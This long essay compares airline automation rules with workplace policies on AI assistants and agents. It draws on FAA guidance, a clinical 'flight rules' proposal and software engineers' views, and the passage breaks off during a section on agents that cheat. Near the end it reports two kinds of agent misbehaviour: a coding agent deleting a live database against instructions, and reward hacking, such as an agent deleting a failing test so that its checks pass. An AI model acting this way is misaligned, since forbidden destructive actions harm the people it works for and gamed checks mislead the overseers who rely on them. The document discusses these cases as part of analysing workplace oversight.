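# Airline automation rules as a model for workplace rules on AI assistants

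## How airlines govern automation and how workplaces govern AI

Airline automation rules are airlines' written instructions to their pilots on using automated flying systems. They cover when to use those systems, when to switch them off, how pilots keep up their hand flying and which pilot monitors what. Employers in other fields now face a similar problem, because their staff use AI assistants (which answer, draft or suggest while a person carries out the work) and AI agents (which carry out multi-step tasks themselves, using tools such as a code editor or email). Some people think employers should borrow the airline rules. Others think most work is too unlike flying for the comparison to help, and some think people should keep up only the skills that are worth the effort. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the airline rules and employers' existing AI rules contain.

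### One flight, four systems, two pilots

A modern airliner has four main automated systems that manage its path and speed, called autoflight systems here. At the gate, the pilots type the route and the aircraft's weight into the flight management system, a computer that works out the path to follow and the speeds and altitudes along it. The other systems follow its output, so typing errors matter. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, cites an industry sample in which pilots failed to notice 44% of such errors.

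Pilots usually fly the takeoff by hand, with help. The flight director shows the pilot how far to raise the nose or bank the wings to stay on the path, typically with bars on the main display, but it does not move the controls. The autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. Some way into the climb, the pilot switches on the autopilot, which steers the aircraft along the path the flight director was showing. All four systems then run together for most of the flight. When an air traffic controller asks for a new altitude, the pilot dials it in on a panel and checks the display to see that the autopilot has responded as intended.

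The descent can be harder, because the aircraft has to descend and slow down at the same time, and a late change of route can leave it too high or too fast. If the computed descent isn't working, the pilot can select a simpler autopilot mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. Near the runway, the pilot usually switches the autopilot off and lands by hand. According to the FAA, pilots fly by hand for only a small portion of the average flight, usually just the takeoff and landing.

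Pilots can switch these systems on and off separately. A pilot might steer by hand while the autothrottle controls thrust, or leave the autopilot on and set the thrust by hand. Both count as manual flight, which the FAA defines as flying in which the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust, even if some automated systems are on. The FAA's *Recommendation 16-10*, a 2016 proposal from a committee that advises the agency on airline training, also distinguishes guidance from control. The flight management system and the flight director provide guidance by computing and displaying the path, while the autopilot and autothrottle provide control by moving the aircraft along it. This distinction roughly parallels the one between AI assistants, which suggest actions, and AI agents, which take them, though an agent usually works out the plan as well.

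Two pilots share the work. The pilot flying controls the flightpath, meaning the aircraft's trajectory and its energy (roughly, its speed, height and available thrust). The pilot monitoring checks the flightpath, calls out any deviation, supports the other pilot and steps in if necessary. The captain and the first officer can each take either role, and they swap by saying so aloud. Switching on the autopilot doesn't change their roles. The FAA treats the pilot flying as controlling the airplane whether the autoflight systems are on or off.

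### Who decides what

The rules for the autopilot come from different people and do different jobs. The aircraft manufacturer's design philosophy guides its engineers in deciding how the systems behave. The airline's operating policy sets out how and when its pilots should use those systems. Standard operating procedures turn that policy into steps that every crew carries out in the same way.

For typing errors, the manufacturer decides what the flight management system will accept and display. An airline might then adopt a policy that crews catch bad entries before they affect the flightpath. To carry out that policy, some airlines use a procedure the FAA calls "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene". In flight, a pilot confirms each entry with the other pilot, activates it, watches what the aircraft does, and intervenes if the aircraft does not respond as expected.

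Airlines play a large part in setting automation policy. The FAA committee found that policies varied widely even among airlines that had started from the same manufacturer's philosophy, and that some were so vague that they left the choice of method to the crew. Airlines with mixed fleets tended to write one set of procedures for all their aircraft, which left out systems that only some of the aircraft had.

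The same division works reasonably well for AI. The company that develops a model decides how it behaves, the employer decides what staff may use it for, and a team's checklists and automatic checks serve as its procedures. An employer that writes one AI policy for a chatbot, a coding agent and a meeting transcriber is in much the same position as the airline with the mixed fleet.

### The FAA's 2022 guidance

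*Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123) is the main US guidance on airline automation. The FAA issued it on November 21, 2022 and still lists it as active. It is for airlines, smaller commuter and charter operators, and training centers, and for now it covers jets with more than one pilot. Flightpath management means planning, carrying out and checking the aircraft's path and energy, by hand or by machine. The circular gives advice on manual flight, managing automated systems, monitoring and managing energy.

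The circular does not have the force of law, so the "should" it uses throughout is milder than it looks from outside. Federal regulations require airlines to train pilots in all of these topics, and the circular advises airlines on how to do it. The FAA presents this advice as one acceptable way to meet the regulations and will consider others that an airline proposes. When an airline follows the advice, it writes it into its own manuals and trains its crews on it, so its pilots work under the airline's rules.

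The circular came 26 years after a 1996 FAA report identified weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. A joint working group of regulators, industry and researchers updated that report in 2013, and from 2015 the training committee issued the recommendations on which the circular is based.

The focus of the rules also shifted from automation to the flightpath. Many airlines had an "automation policy" on when to use the autopilot and related systems. The FAA committee thought that a policy dealing only with automation can shift responsibility for the flightpath to the automation, when it should stay with the pilots. It proposed that airlines instead write a policy on managing the flightpath and treat automation as one set of tools for doing so. The FAA adopted the proposal in the circular.

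Four airline practices matter most for the comparison with AI at work:

- Automation levels are named steps on a single scale from all work done by hand to all work done by machine. Some airlines have used them, though the FAA now advises against rigid definitions for anything between the two ends.
- Step-down rules tell pilots when to move to less automation or take over by hand.
- Manual practice is hand flying on ordinary flights and in the simulator, so that pilots can still do it when they have to.
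- Monitoring duties make one pilot responsible for checking the other's control of the flightpath, and set out what that pilot does when something is off.

### What employers' AI rules cover in 2026

Many employers have no comprehensive rules for AI. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38% of organizations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% have a limited policy and 25% have none, although 90% of respondents believe that employees in their organization use AI. The share without a policy may well be higher elsewhere, because organizations that employ such specialists probably take governance more seriously than most.

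Workplace AI policies, where they exist, tend to start with which tools staff may use and what data they may put into them. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), updated in April 2026, lets staff with a business need use approved tools and any online tools that their work devices can reach, except DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Staff need a governance board's approval before giving any tool personal data, sensitive documents or unpublished code, and again before putting an approved tool to a significantly different use. GitLab, a software company, publishes a similar rule in its internal handbook. *AI in Developer Experience* bars one of its engineering teams from putting confidential data into outside AI tools.

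Many staff may not know about such rules. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in which 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy. WalkMe, the company behind the survey, helps employers get staff to adopt new software, so it has a commercial interest in finding confusion, but the numbers are plausible.

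Rules on disclosing AI use are patchier. DWP staff must declare their use of AI if someone asks, for example through a freedom of information request. The department is stricter with its suppliers, who must declare which tools they use and provide evidence of how they got the output. In early findings from ISACA's (2026) poll, 18% of respondents said their employer requires disclosure and enforces the rule, 20% said enforcement is inconsistent, and 32% said there is no requirement. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined 118 AI policies from open-source software projects, which anyone can offer code to, and found that 78% allow contributions made with AI. Most of the projects that welcome such contributions also stress disclosure and human review.

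Rules requiring human review appear almost everywhere. DWP staff must check the accuracy, reliability and credibility of what a tool produces. In *Using AI*, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) tells one of its teams to check everything, and adds that it may be best not to use AI for unfamiliar tasks because a person may not be able to check the result. Oxide, a computer maker, holds employees responsible for whatever they produce, however much automation they use, and GitLab's *Guiding Principles* keep team members accountable for work they delegate to AI. This is very close to the FAA's position on pilots. Practice seems to lag behind these rules. In an ISACA survey, only 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions beforehand, while 26% said people review selected actions afterwards, 11% said people step in only after an alert, and 20% did not know.

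Some workplace rules push staff to use AI more, and these have no real counterpart in the FAA's guidance. ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad* quotes Julia Liuson, a Microsoft executive, telling staff that using AI is "no longer optional". In *Duo-First Development*, GitLab expects its engineers to use Duo, its own AI assistant, to write up issues, draft code changes, run a first review, start tests and generate documentation. Duolingo, the language-learning company, had planned to count AI use in performance reviews but has since backed off, as Munis (2026) reports in *‘I’m not going to force you’*.

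### Which airline practices employers already have

Most of these rules focus on the tool, covering which one employees may use, what data they may enter, and how they must label the output. In that respect they closely resemble the automation policies that the FAA's advisers wanted airlines to replace. Some employers have gone further, and their rules include parts of the airline approach.

Levels are the clearest case, though DWP's policy has none. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* describes five levels of autonomy for coding agents. At the first, the engineer writes everything and the AI offers to complete lines. At the fifth, people set the architecture and the quality standard, and the agent does everything else. Before a team moves past the first level, its code repository has to reach a "solid" grade on automatic checks, documentation, testing and review. Code.mil's *AI &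 Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the US Defense Department's guidance for software teams, also uses numbered levels. It recommends that teams working with data above a certain sensitivity grade stay at levels 0 and 1 until they have tested their controls.

Under GitLab's test, a repository has to qualify before a team gives the agent more autonomy, but GitLab names no condition under which the team should take some of it back. The closest thing to such a rule that employers commonly discuss is an emergency stop. In ISACA's write-up of the same poll (2026), only 12% of respondents say their organization has a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% do not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. Even a well-tested emergency stop would cover only part of what pilots do, because a pilot can also switch from the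 computed descent to a simpler mode when there is no emergency and leave most of the automation on.

Neither DWP's policy nor GitLab's playbook calls for practice without AI. This is the largest gap, and a mandate to use AI widens it, because an engineer who follows GitLab's instructions drafts each change with Duo before editing by hand. Workers still do plenty of tasks without AI. Lichtenberg reports that 54% of workers in the WalkMe survey had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the job manually. But people who avoid a tool they distrust are not practicing in the pilots' sense, because nobody has chosen which skills they should keep or checks whether they still have them. The GDS advice similarly relies on staff knowing a task well enough to catch the AI's mistakes, and it would stop working if they gradually lost that knowledge.

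Monitoring is harder to score. Human review is a kind of monitoring, and software teams often have a second person do it, which is more than DWP asks for, but it usually happens after the work is finished. GitLab tells engineers to "stay out of the loop" while an agent is working and to save their time for design decisions and code review. A pilot who did that would be breaking the most basic rule in the circular. GitLab has a decent reason for the difference, since a proposed code change can wait for a reviewer in a way that an aircraft in flight can't. That reason weakens once an agent can deploy its own changes.

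### An invented payments team

The running example here is an invented team of eight engineers who maintain a service that takes card payments for online shops. Their AI agent can read a description of a problem, write code to fix it, test that code and deploy it (put it into live use). In a real case, GitLab says four of its engineers produced a codebase of 135,000 lines, 95% of it AI-generated, through 259 proposed changes in two weeks, or more than six changes per engineer per working day.

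The team's employer has a fairly typical AI policy for 2026. It has approved the agent, forbids giving it cardholders' data, and asks for a label on every change the agent wrote. One engineer must approve each change before deployment. The engineers take week-long turns on call to deal with faults in the live service. Two of the eight joined after the agent was introduced and have never repaired a live fault without it.

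Suppose that on a Friday afternoon an engineer skims and approves a change to how the service retries failed payments, and the agent deploys it that evening. Within an hour, some customers have paid twice. The on-call engineer, one of the two newer ones, asks the agent for a fix, which makes things worse. Everyone has followed the policy, but it doesn't cover whether the agent should have deployed that kind of change by itself, or when the on-call engineer should stop asking it for fixes and take over. It also doesn't require that engineer to have practiced such a repair, or make anyone responsible for watching the service after the change went live.

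## The case for borrowing airline rules

In the payments example, the on-call engineer responds to a fault by asking the agent for another fix, and the fault gets worse. Some American Airlines pilots did something similar in the 1990s. They kept working on the flight computer when they should have been flying the aircraft, and the airline used training to try to stop them. People who want employers to borrow airline rules often start with this episode because it suggests that the problem is old and that somebody has already worked on it.

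### "Children of the magenta line"

In 1996, American Airlines asked Warren Vanderburgh, one of its captains, to address accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from dependence on automation. His group reviewed these events and blamed 68% of them on mismanaged automation, according to *Stepping down in automation* (2020), an article in the pilots' magazine Air Facts. "Mismanaged automation" is a broad label and the airline did the review itself, so the figure is weak evidence about other airlines.

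Vanderburgh taught a class on the problem at the airline's training academy in Dallas in April 1997. He called it "Children of the Magenta Line", after the magenta line that marks the planned route on the navigation display. The airline filmed it, and pilots still watch the video.

The trouble typically began with a late change of plan. A controller might give the crew a new route during the descent, and the aircraft would keep descending while a pilot entered the route into the computer. In *Magenta line*, a column for an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, Deener describes crews who became overloaded and lost track of their situation while looking down at the equipment. According to Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA*, the danger the class stressed most was reprogramming the computer under time pressure.

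Vanderburgh told pilots to match the automation level to the task. He described three levels: flying by hand, briefly using simple autopilot modes to do things like hold a heading or a rate of descent, and letting the flight management system direct the autopilot for hours. He told pilots to step down a level when things went wrong or got complicated. For the new route, that means dialing in a heading and a rate of descent before typing in the route. A pilot near the ground who wonders what the automation is doing should disconnect it, get the aircraft under control, and only then look for the cause.

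The phrase has since shifted somewhat in meaning and, as Deener notes, is now shorthand for pilots who can manage the systems but can't fly well by hand. The 1997 advice was largely about attention and choice, since even a pilot who flies very well by hand can spend too long typing. An employer therefore needs a step-down rule for staff who could do the job but take over too late, and practice for staff who can't do it.

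*Cockpit Automation*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes automation dependency as a state in which pilots feel fully confident of controlling the aircraft only when they are using all of its automation. It usually comes from a mix of poor knowledge of the systems and poor manual flying. Such pilots will probably be slow to switch to a lower level of automation, even when the rules require it.

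### Flight rules for doctors

The most developed proposal for applying airline practice to AI comes from medicine. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that hospitals should learn from aviation's experience with automation. Seven of the ten authors work at eye hospitals and university eye departments, and the other three work in the flight safety department of the German airline Lufthansa. The paper is an opinion article with no new data.

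Ong and colleagues start with a cycle in which automation takes over routine work and people get worse at it because they practice less. Their weaker skills make it riskier to rely on them, which strengthens the case for automating more. The idea comes from *Children of the Magenta (Automation Paradox, pt. 1)*, a 2015 episode of the podcast 99% Invisible in which William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The captain had logged 346 hours in the previous six months but had controlled an aircraft himself for only about four of them. People disagree about how far this lack of practice explains the crash.

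The cycle is dangerous only while people still have to take over from the automation. Langewiesche expects it to end in pilotless aircraft, with automation so reliable that humans would just get in the way. Ong and colleagues are concerned with the period before that, when automation handles nearly everything and someone out of practice has to deal with the rare failure. They think medicine may already be entering that period, and cite a study in which doctors accustomed to AI-assisted colonoscopy found fewer growths without the AI.

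They don't conclude that doctors should use less AI. They set the amount of automation against what they call clinician agency, which is roughly how far clinicians exercise their own judgment, and get four combinations:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High agency** | Traditional apprenticeship, with doctors learning by doing the work | Doctor and AI work as partners, and the doctor stays in charge |
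| **Low agency** | Manual work under protocols so rigid that they leave no room for judgment | Complacency, with doctors going along with the AI |

They want medicine in the top right. Removing AI doesn't by itself restore judgment, since a doctor who follows a rigid protocol by hand isn't exercising much judgment either. The payments engineer who skimmed and approved the Friday change is in the bottom right. One remedy is to have that engineer write the code by hand, but a review that required some thought might also work.

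### The five recommendations

Ong and colleagues first recommend measuring how well clinicians perform without AI. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low or the weather is good, and Ong and colleagues want hospitals to consider a minimum amount of unaided practice, meaning tasks done without AI to keep or test a skill. Hospitals rarely test doctors' diagnostic accuracy after they pass their specialist exams, although the UK's screening program for diabetic eye disease regularly tests the people who grade its images. A hospital could also track how often its doctors agree with the AI. Near-total agreement might mean that doctors have stopped thinking or just that the AI is usually right, and results from the unaided cases would help show which.

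Ong and colleagues also suggest that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until the trainees have basic competence. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, but someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, which Ong and colleagues call "never skilling". This recommendation has less support from airline practice. Vanderburgh warned in his class about pilots who rely on automation, but the article cites no airline rule on what trainees must learn first. It does cite operating limits, which are the stated conditions in which a system has been shown to work and outside which operators may not use it. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system when the crosswind is above the system's maximum. Ong and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build generative AI with limits like these.

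They also want the profession to agree on what every clinician who uses AI should know about it, including how it tends to fail and where it may be biased, and to update that knowledge as the tools change. The article gives no airline precedent for this proposal. The closest is probably the type rating, a qualification pilots must earn for each type of large aircraft they fly. Few employers require anything similar before giving staff an AI agent.

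The fourth recommendation, simulation, has a much firmer basis. Airline pilots must spend a set amount of time in realistic simulators, and Ong and colleagues give the European Union's requirement as 48 hours every three years. Some eye surgeons already rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery in a similar way, though not systematically. Under the proposal, clinicians would practise on simulated AI failures to learn when to trust, question or override the AI. Where AI use is routine, hospitals could also switch it off without warning to see how staff cope. Afterwards, clinicians would talk through the decisions they had made with AI, a practice modelled on pilots' regular checks of altitude, fuel and time remaining against the flight plan. A software team could run such drills with little effort by breaking a copy of its service on a quiet morning. The two newer payments engineers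 would then have repaired at least one fault by hand before their first Friday on call.

Clinicians should understand what their AI is doing well enough to know when to stop using it. A similar rule requires pilots to reduce or disconnect the automation when they no longer understand it. A doctor wouldn't need to know how a neural network works, but should be able to see which factors raised a patient's risk score. However, a detailed but misleading explanation can make people trust a wrong answer.

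Ong and colleagues say they are offering principles rather than a blueprint because healthcare settings vary so much. They also concede that patients vary in ways that aircraft don't, and that aviation has stronger and better-funded central oversight. Their recommendations are correspondingly loose and don't specify how many unaided cases a doctor should handle or how often a hospital should run a drill. An employer who adopted them would have to work that out.

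The best evidence Ong and colleagues give that other fields can adopt airline practices is that medicine has already adopted several, including surgical checklists, simulation training and error reporting that doesn't automatically assign blame. But they acknowledge that preventable errors still cause many deaths and injuries in hospitals, while the death rate for airline passengers has been halving every decade. They attribute part of this gap to differences in oversight, and ask regulators to consider the clinician and the AI together, not just certify the AI as a medical device.

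### The same case in software

Software engineers have reached a similar position. In *Children Of The MagentAI*, Rudis (2025) treats Vanderburgh's class as a warning for programmers and security analysts. He sees developers who rely on generated code losing their grasp of how a system fits together, much as pilots absorbed in the flight computer lost track of speed and height. He also describes a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to make any changes.

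Several of his remedies resemble airline practices. Teams practice working unaided on "AI-free Fridays" or in exercises where they solve a problem with little or no AI. Developers must be able to explain any code they submit, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and reviewers must show that they understand a change before approving it. Teams also keep a manual way of doing everything that depends on AI, and they run regular "dependency audits" to find which processes would stop without it.

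Rudis acknowledges that software work differs from flying. A pilot may have seconds to react, while a software team can usually work on a problem together for longer. He thinks this makes the airline approach easier to adopt, because teams have more room for deliberate practice. But a codebase changes much more from year to year than an aircraft does, so understanding goes out of date faster. Competition also pushes technology firms to adopt AI quickly, while regulation slowed automation in aviation. In a blog post introducing the paper, *Are We Becoming Children of the MagentAI?*, he adds that no regulator makes technology workers keep up their skills.

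The evidence that these practices work is weak. Rudis credits most of them to "forward-thinking" or "leading" organizations that he doesn't name, and he gives no results from them. Much of his other evidence concerns layoffs, security flaws and productivity rather than lost skill. One trial he cites found that experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they were 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the finding that people misjudged how much AI was helping them may still hold. It is a reason to test skills instead of asking staff whether they still have them.

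### The co-pilot metaphor

Many companies already call AI assistants "co-pilots", a term from aviation. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) defend the metaphor because it puts the person in charge. The co-pilot has real skills, can watch for trouble and can take over tasks, but the pilot makes the critical decisions and answers for the flight. Both work at Microsoft, which sells assistants under the name Copilot, so they have an interest in the term, but their argument doesn't depend on the product.

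They then use the metaphor to introduce four problems well known in aviation. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. They struggle to take over suddenly when they haven't been following events, and they lose skills they don't use. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Much of this goes back to "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks. One of the ironies is that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails.

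Most of their advice is for the designers of AI products, whose position is like the aircraft manufacturer's rather than the airline's. They advise designers to keep users involved in the work, to have the system show how confident it is, and to consider having the AI check the person instead of the other way around. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, also accepts that people may prefer to let AI work without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and they understand its behavior well. This is fairly close to the view that only some human skills are worth the effort.

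The co-pilot metaphor fits real cockpits less well than it seems. Sellen and Horvitz describe the co-pilot as subservient, but first officers regularly fly while the captain monitors. They also cite the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, as a case of junior crew who were too reluctant to challenge a captain. Using "co-pilot" for both AI assistants and AI agents also obscures a difference between them. An engineer who writes code while an assistant suggests lines is in the role of the pilot flying. When an agent writes, tests and deploys the change, the engineer is in the role of the pilot monitoring, and needs the training and duties of that role.

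### What the argument assumes

Without the metaphors, the case for borrowing rests on three premises, and the main disputes about airline rules and AI each test at least one of them:

- People who work with AI show the same weaknesses as pilots who work with automation. The disputes over whether AI weakens skill and whether people can monitor it are about this.
- Aviation has found countermeasures that work. This is at stake in the arguments over fixed automation levels and required practice. The FAA's advice against rigid definitions of the middle levels is an early sign that some airline practices have held up better than others.
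- The countermeasures don't depend on anything peculiar to aircraft. People who think most work is too unlike flying reject this premise outright. It also comes under pressure if office work offers no clear moment for taking a task back from AI, or if nobody outside the company can enforce the rules.

The conclusion also assumes that the countermeasures are worth the effort. Airlines have little choice but to use them, because their pilots may have to land by hand with passengers on board. A company can accept all three premises and still decide that it doesn't mind if its staff forget how to write meeting notes. People who would keep only the skills that justify the effort are mostly disputing this additional assumption.

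The improvement in flight safety gives only limited support to the second premise. Better engines, air traffic control, collision warnings and accident investigation all contributed, and so did automation itself, as 99% Invisible acknowledges. Flying was already very safe when the FAA issued its guidance in 2022, so that guidance can't explain most of the improvement. Earlier reforms didn't remove the problem either. Ong and colleagues describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco, in which the pilots relied on an autothrottle they had set up wrongly and didn't notice that the aircraft was getting too slow. The case for borrowing a particular rule would be stronger with evidence about that rule, such as whether pilots who fly by hand more often cope better when the automation fails.

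## The case that most work is too unlike flying

People who reject the comparison with aviation mostly accept that airline rules work for pilots, but they argue that the rules depend on features of flying that other work lacks. A pilot has a measurable goal and sees mistakes quickly. The autopilot has known limits, and its failures are easy to notice. If a lawyer's or programmer's work has none of these features, rules that rely on them may not help much.

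### A doctor's objection to the autopilot metaphor

The physician Lazarus (2026) attacks the comparison most directly in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*. He was answering another doctor, whose flight had landed automatically in near-zero visibility with 140 people on board. That doctor wondered how long it would be before medicine handled its trickiest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus finds the idea elegant but dangerous.

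Automatic landing is a narrow task. The runway doesn't move, the physics is predictable, and pilots use the system for fewer than 1% of landings, under explicit rules. The hardest problems in medicine are ambiguous and keep changing, and people may disagree about the goal. An elderly patient, for example, may prefer a few good months at home to a longer time in hospital. Investigators can usually trace a failure of flight automation to something familiar, such as a bad sensor or a gap in training. When medical care fails, the causes can include fear, money, mistrust and bad timing. Lazarus regards these as part of the work of care, not as noise to filter out.

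He also distrusts how companies build medical AI. Engineers in a tightly regulated industry designed automatic landing after decades of accident investigations. Developers of medical AI often train it on incomplete and biased data, and they have commercial reasons to expand quickly. If such a system misses a cancer, it is unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is accountable to the patient.

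This opinion article has no data, but it makes a good case against handing difficult diagnoses to a machine. Its case against borrowing pilots' rules is much weaker. Lazarus calls autopilot "abdication", yet by his own account pilots oversee an automatic landing before, during and after it. He ends by recommending another model from aviation, the pilot who understands how automation fails, knows when to question the instruments, and stays responsible while the machine flies. That is very close to what Ong and colleagues want from doctors.

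To argue that this second model fails too, skeptics would therefore have to show that people in other jobs can't tell when to question their instruments, or can't do anything useful once they have. The differences from flying in task, feedback, limits and type of failure all affect whether people can do these things.

### Work without a known path

A pilot can usually say exactly how far the aircraft is from its target, such as 100 feet low or 10 knots fast. The displays show both the desired path and the actual one, so the pilot monitoring can compare them at a glance. A lawyer checking an AI-drafted memo has no comparable reference. Two good lawyers may give different advice on the same contract without either being wrong. The surest way to check the memo is to redo the research, which uses up most of the time the AI saved.

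Even experienced people often disagree about which piece of work is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how AI compares with human experts, describes a test in which OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI had professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The professionals had an average of fourteen years' experience, but agreement between graders was limited. A rule telling staff to step in when the AI makes a mistake is hard to follow if they can't agree on what good work looks like.

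The reply is that parts of flying can't be measured either. No display shows whether to turn back for a sick passenger or how much extra fuel to carry for a storm that may not arrive. Airlines write precise rules where they can and leave the rest to judgment. Parts of office work also have right answers. A law firm can check that the cases in a memo exist, the quotations match and the filing deadline is correct, even if nobody can score the advice itself.

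Skeptics can fairly reply that the parts of a job with clear right answers are also the parts that AI is learning fastest. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has overtaken experts mainly on tasks that are bounded, well specified and easy to evaluate. One of their examples is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 20% for generalist physicians. Those physicians couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues, so the gap in ordinary practice is probably smaller.

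Researchers could score these cases because each had an accepted diagnosis. If AI takes over most work of that kind, people will be left with questions that have no agreed answer, and comparing the actual path with the desired one won't help them much. This part of the skeptics' case gets stronger as AI improves.

### How long a mistake stays hidden

Most work probably differs from flying more in its feedback than in its lack of a right answer. The difference is easiest to see in particular mistakes, starting with one made during a landing.

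Suppose an airliner is 1,000 feet above the runway and 25 knots too fast. Airlines typically require the aircraft to be on the right path, close to its target speed and set up for landing by about this height. If it isn't, the approach counts as unstable and the crew should "go around", meaning climb away and try again. Both pilots can see the speed on their displays, and the pilot monitoring should call it out within seconds. Going around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes. But the aircraft is less than a minute and a half from touchdown, and if it lands too fast on a short runway, it may not stop in time.

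The problem with the payments team's Friday change took longer to show. Within an hour, some customers had paid twice, and the team probably heard about it from them or from an automatic alert. The engineers can restore the previous code in minutes and refund the money, though some customers may not return. If the same change also recorded some refunds in the wrong month, everything would appear to work until an accountant tried to close the year's books.

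Suppose a company asks its lawyer whether it can leave a supply contract early. The lawyer drafts a memo with an AI assistant, and the memo overlooks a clause requiring six months' notice. Nothing visible happens when the lawyer sends it. A month later the company gives 30 days' notice, and the supplier's lawyers point out the clause. One email would have corrected the mistake before the company gave notice, but now the company may owe damages. If it had kept the contract for some other reason, perhaps nobody would ever have noticed the mistake.

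| Mistake | When it shows | Who notices | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach too fast | Within seconds | The pilot monitoring | Yes, by going around, until about touchdown |
| Customers charged twice | Within an hour | Customers, or an automatic alert | Mostly, with the old code and refunds |
| Refunds in the wrong month | Up to a year later | An accountant | Yes, but the cost grows each month |
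| Missed notice clause | Weeks later, or never | The other side's lawyers | Only until the client acts |

A step-down rule depends on some sign that things are going wrong, and the lawyer doesn't get one in time. Slow feedback also makes it harder to learn. A pilot who flies an approach by hand sees immediately how well it is going, but a lawyer who writes a memo without AI may never find out whether it was any good. For the same reason, the lawyer might go on trusting a poor AI assistant for years.

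There is little data on how often people can undo an AI agent's mistakes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 41% as causing no real damage, 38% as causing a recoverable loss, 17% as taking real effort or expense to put right, and 3% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of their work. The collection also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which worry the skeptics most.

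But pilots also make mistakes that show up late. If a pilot types the wrong waypoint into the flight computer at the gate, the aircraft may fly normally for hours before it turns the wrong way. Airlines handle this by having the other pilot confirm the entry, not with a step-down rule. The lawyer's memo is much more like that entry than like a landing approach, so the airline practice to borrow is a check before the memo is sent.

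A second pilot can check a typed route by comparing it with the flight plan. An AI-drafted memo is harder to check because the second lawyer has to go back to the contract and think about it. Pilots miss plenty of typing errors even with their easier check, and AI produces so much text that careful second readings take a lot of time.

Employers can also make slow feedback faster. The payments team could release each change to 1% of customers first and compare their payments with everyone else's. A law firm could have someone redo a small sample of memos from scratch. This wouldn't protect every client, but it would show whether the AI often misses clauses. With checks like these, a mistake that might never have surfaced has a reasonable chance of surfacing within a week or two. They won't work for advice that even the people redoing the memos disagree about.

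### Limits that nobody has marked

Pilots can check the crosswind limit on automatic landing before they rely on the system. Ong and colleagues add that engineers designed this kind of automation with explicit failure modes and standard alerts, which can warn pilots when the system is reaching its limits. A language model, by contrast, can produce a wrong answer that reads just like a right one, and if a user asks for its reasoning, the explanation may not be valid either. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models usually stated a confidence of 80–100%, whether or not they were correct. Newer models may well do better, but few employers could say by how much.

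The limits are also hard to guess. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users. Both are normal jobs at an AI company, so someone who had watched the agents do well at the first might easily trust them with the second.

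These limits change quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Lists of what AI can't do also go out of date. Margondai and colleagues cite GAIA, a 2023 test of questions that are simple for people but were hard for AI. When it came out, people scored 92% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 15%, even with extra tools. AI agents have since scored much higher.

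OpenAI's figures also suggest a reply, because they show that an employer can measure limits for itself. It could record how often an agent's work needs fixing on each type of task, bar unattended use where the rate is too high, and test again whenever the model changes. If the supplier allows it, the employer could also keep the old model until the tests are done. This would be roughly an operating limit in the airline sense, though set by the employer without a regulator.

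A limit based on an agent's success rate would still be crude. A pilot can use a wind reading to check whether a particular landing is within limits, but a researcher can't use a 79% success rate to work out whether today's training run is among the one in five that the agent will get wrong. The researcher has to check every run or accept that some problems will get through. Acceptable failure rates also differ. No regulator would approve an automatic landing system that failed one time in five, but that rate is fine for some office work if the person receiving the work knows about it.

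### Agents that cheat

An autopilot can break down or carry out a pilot's mistaken instruction, but it doesn't look for a way to make the altitude display read correctly while the aircraft is at the wrong height. AI agents sometimes do the equivalent, which is known as reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For instance, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the test that fails.

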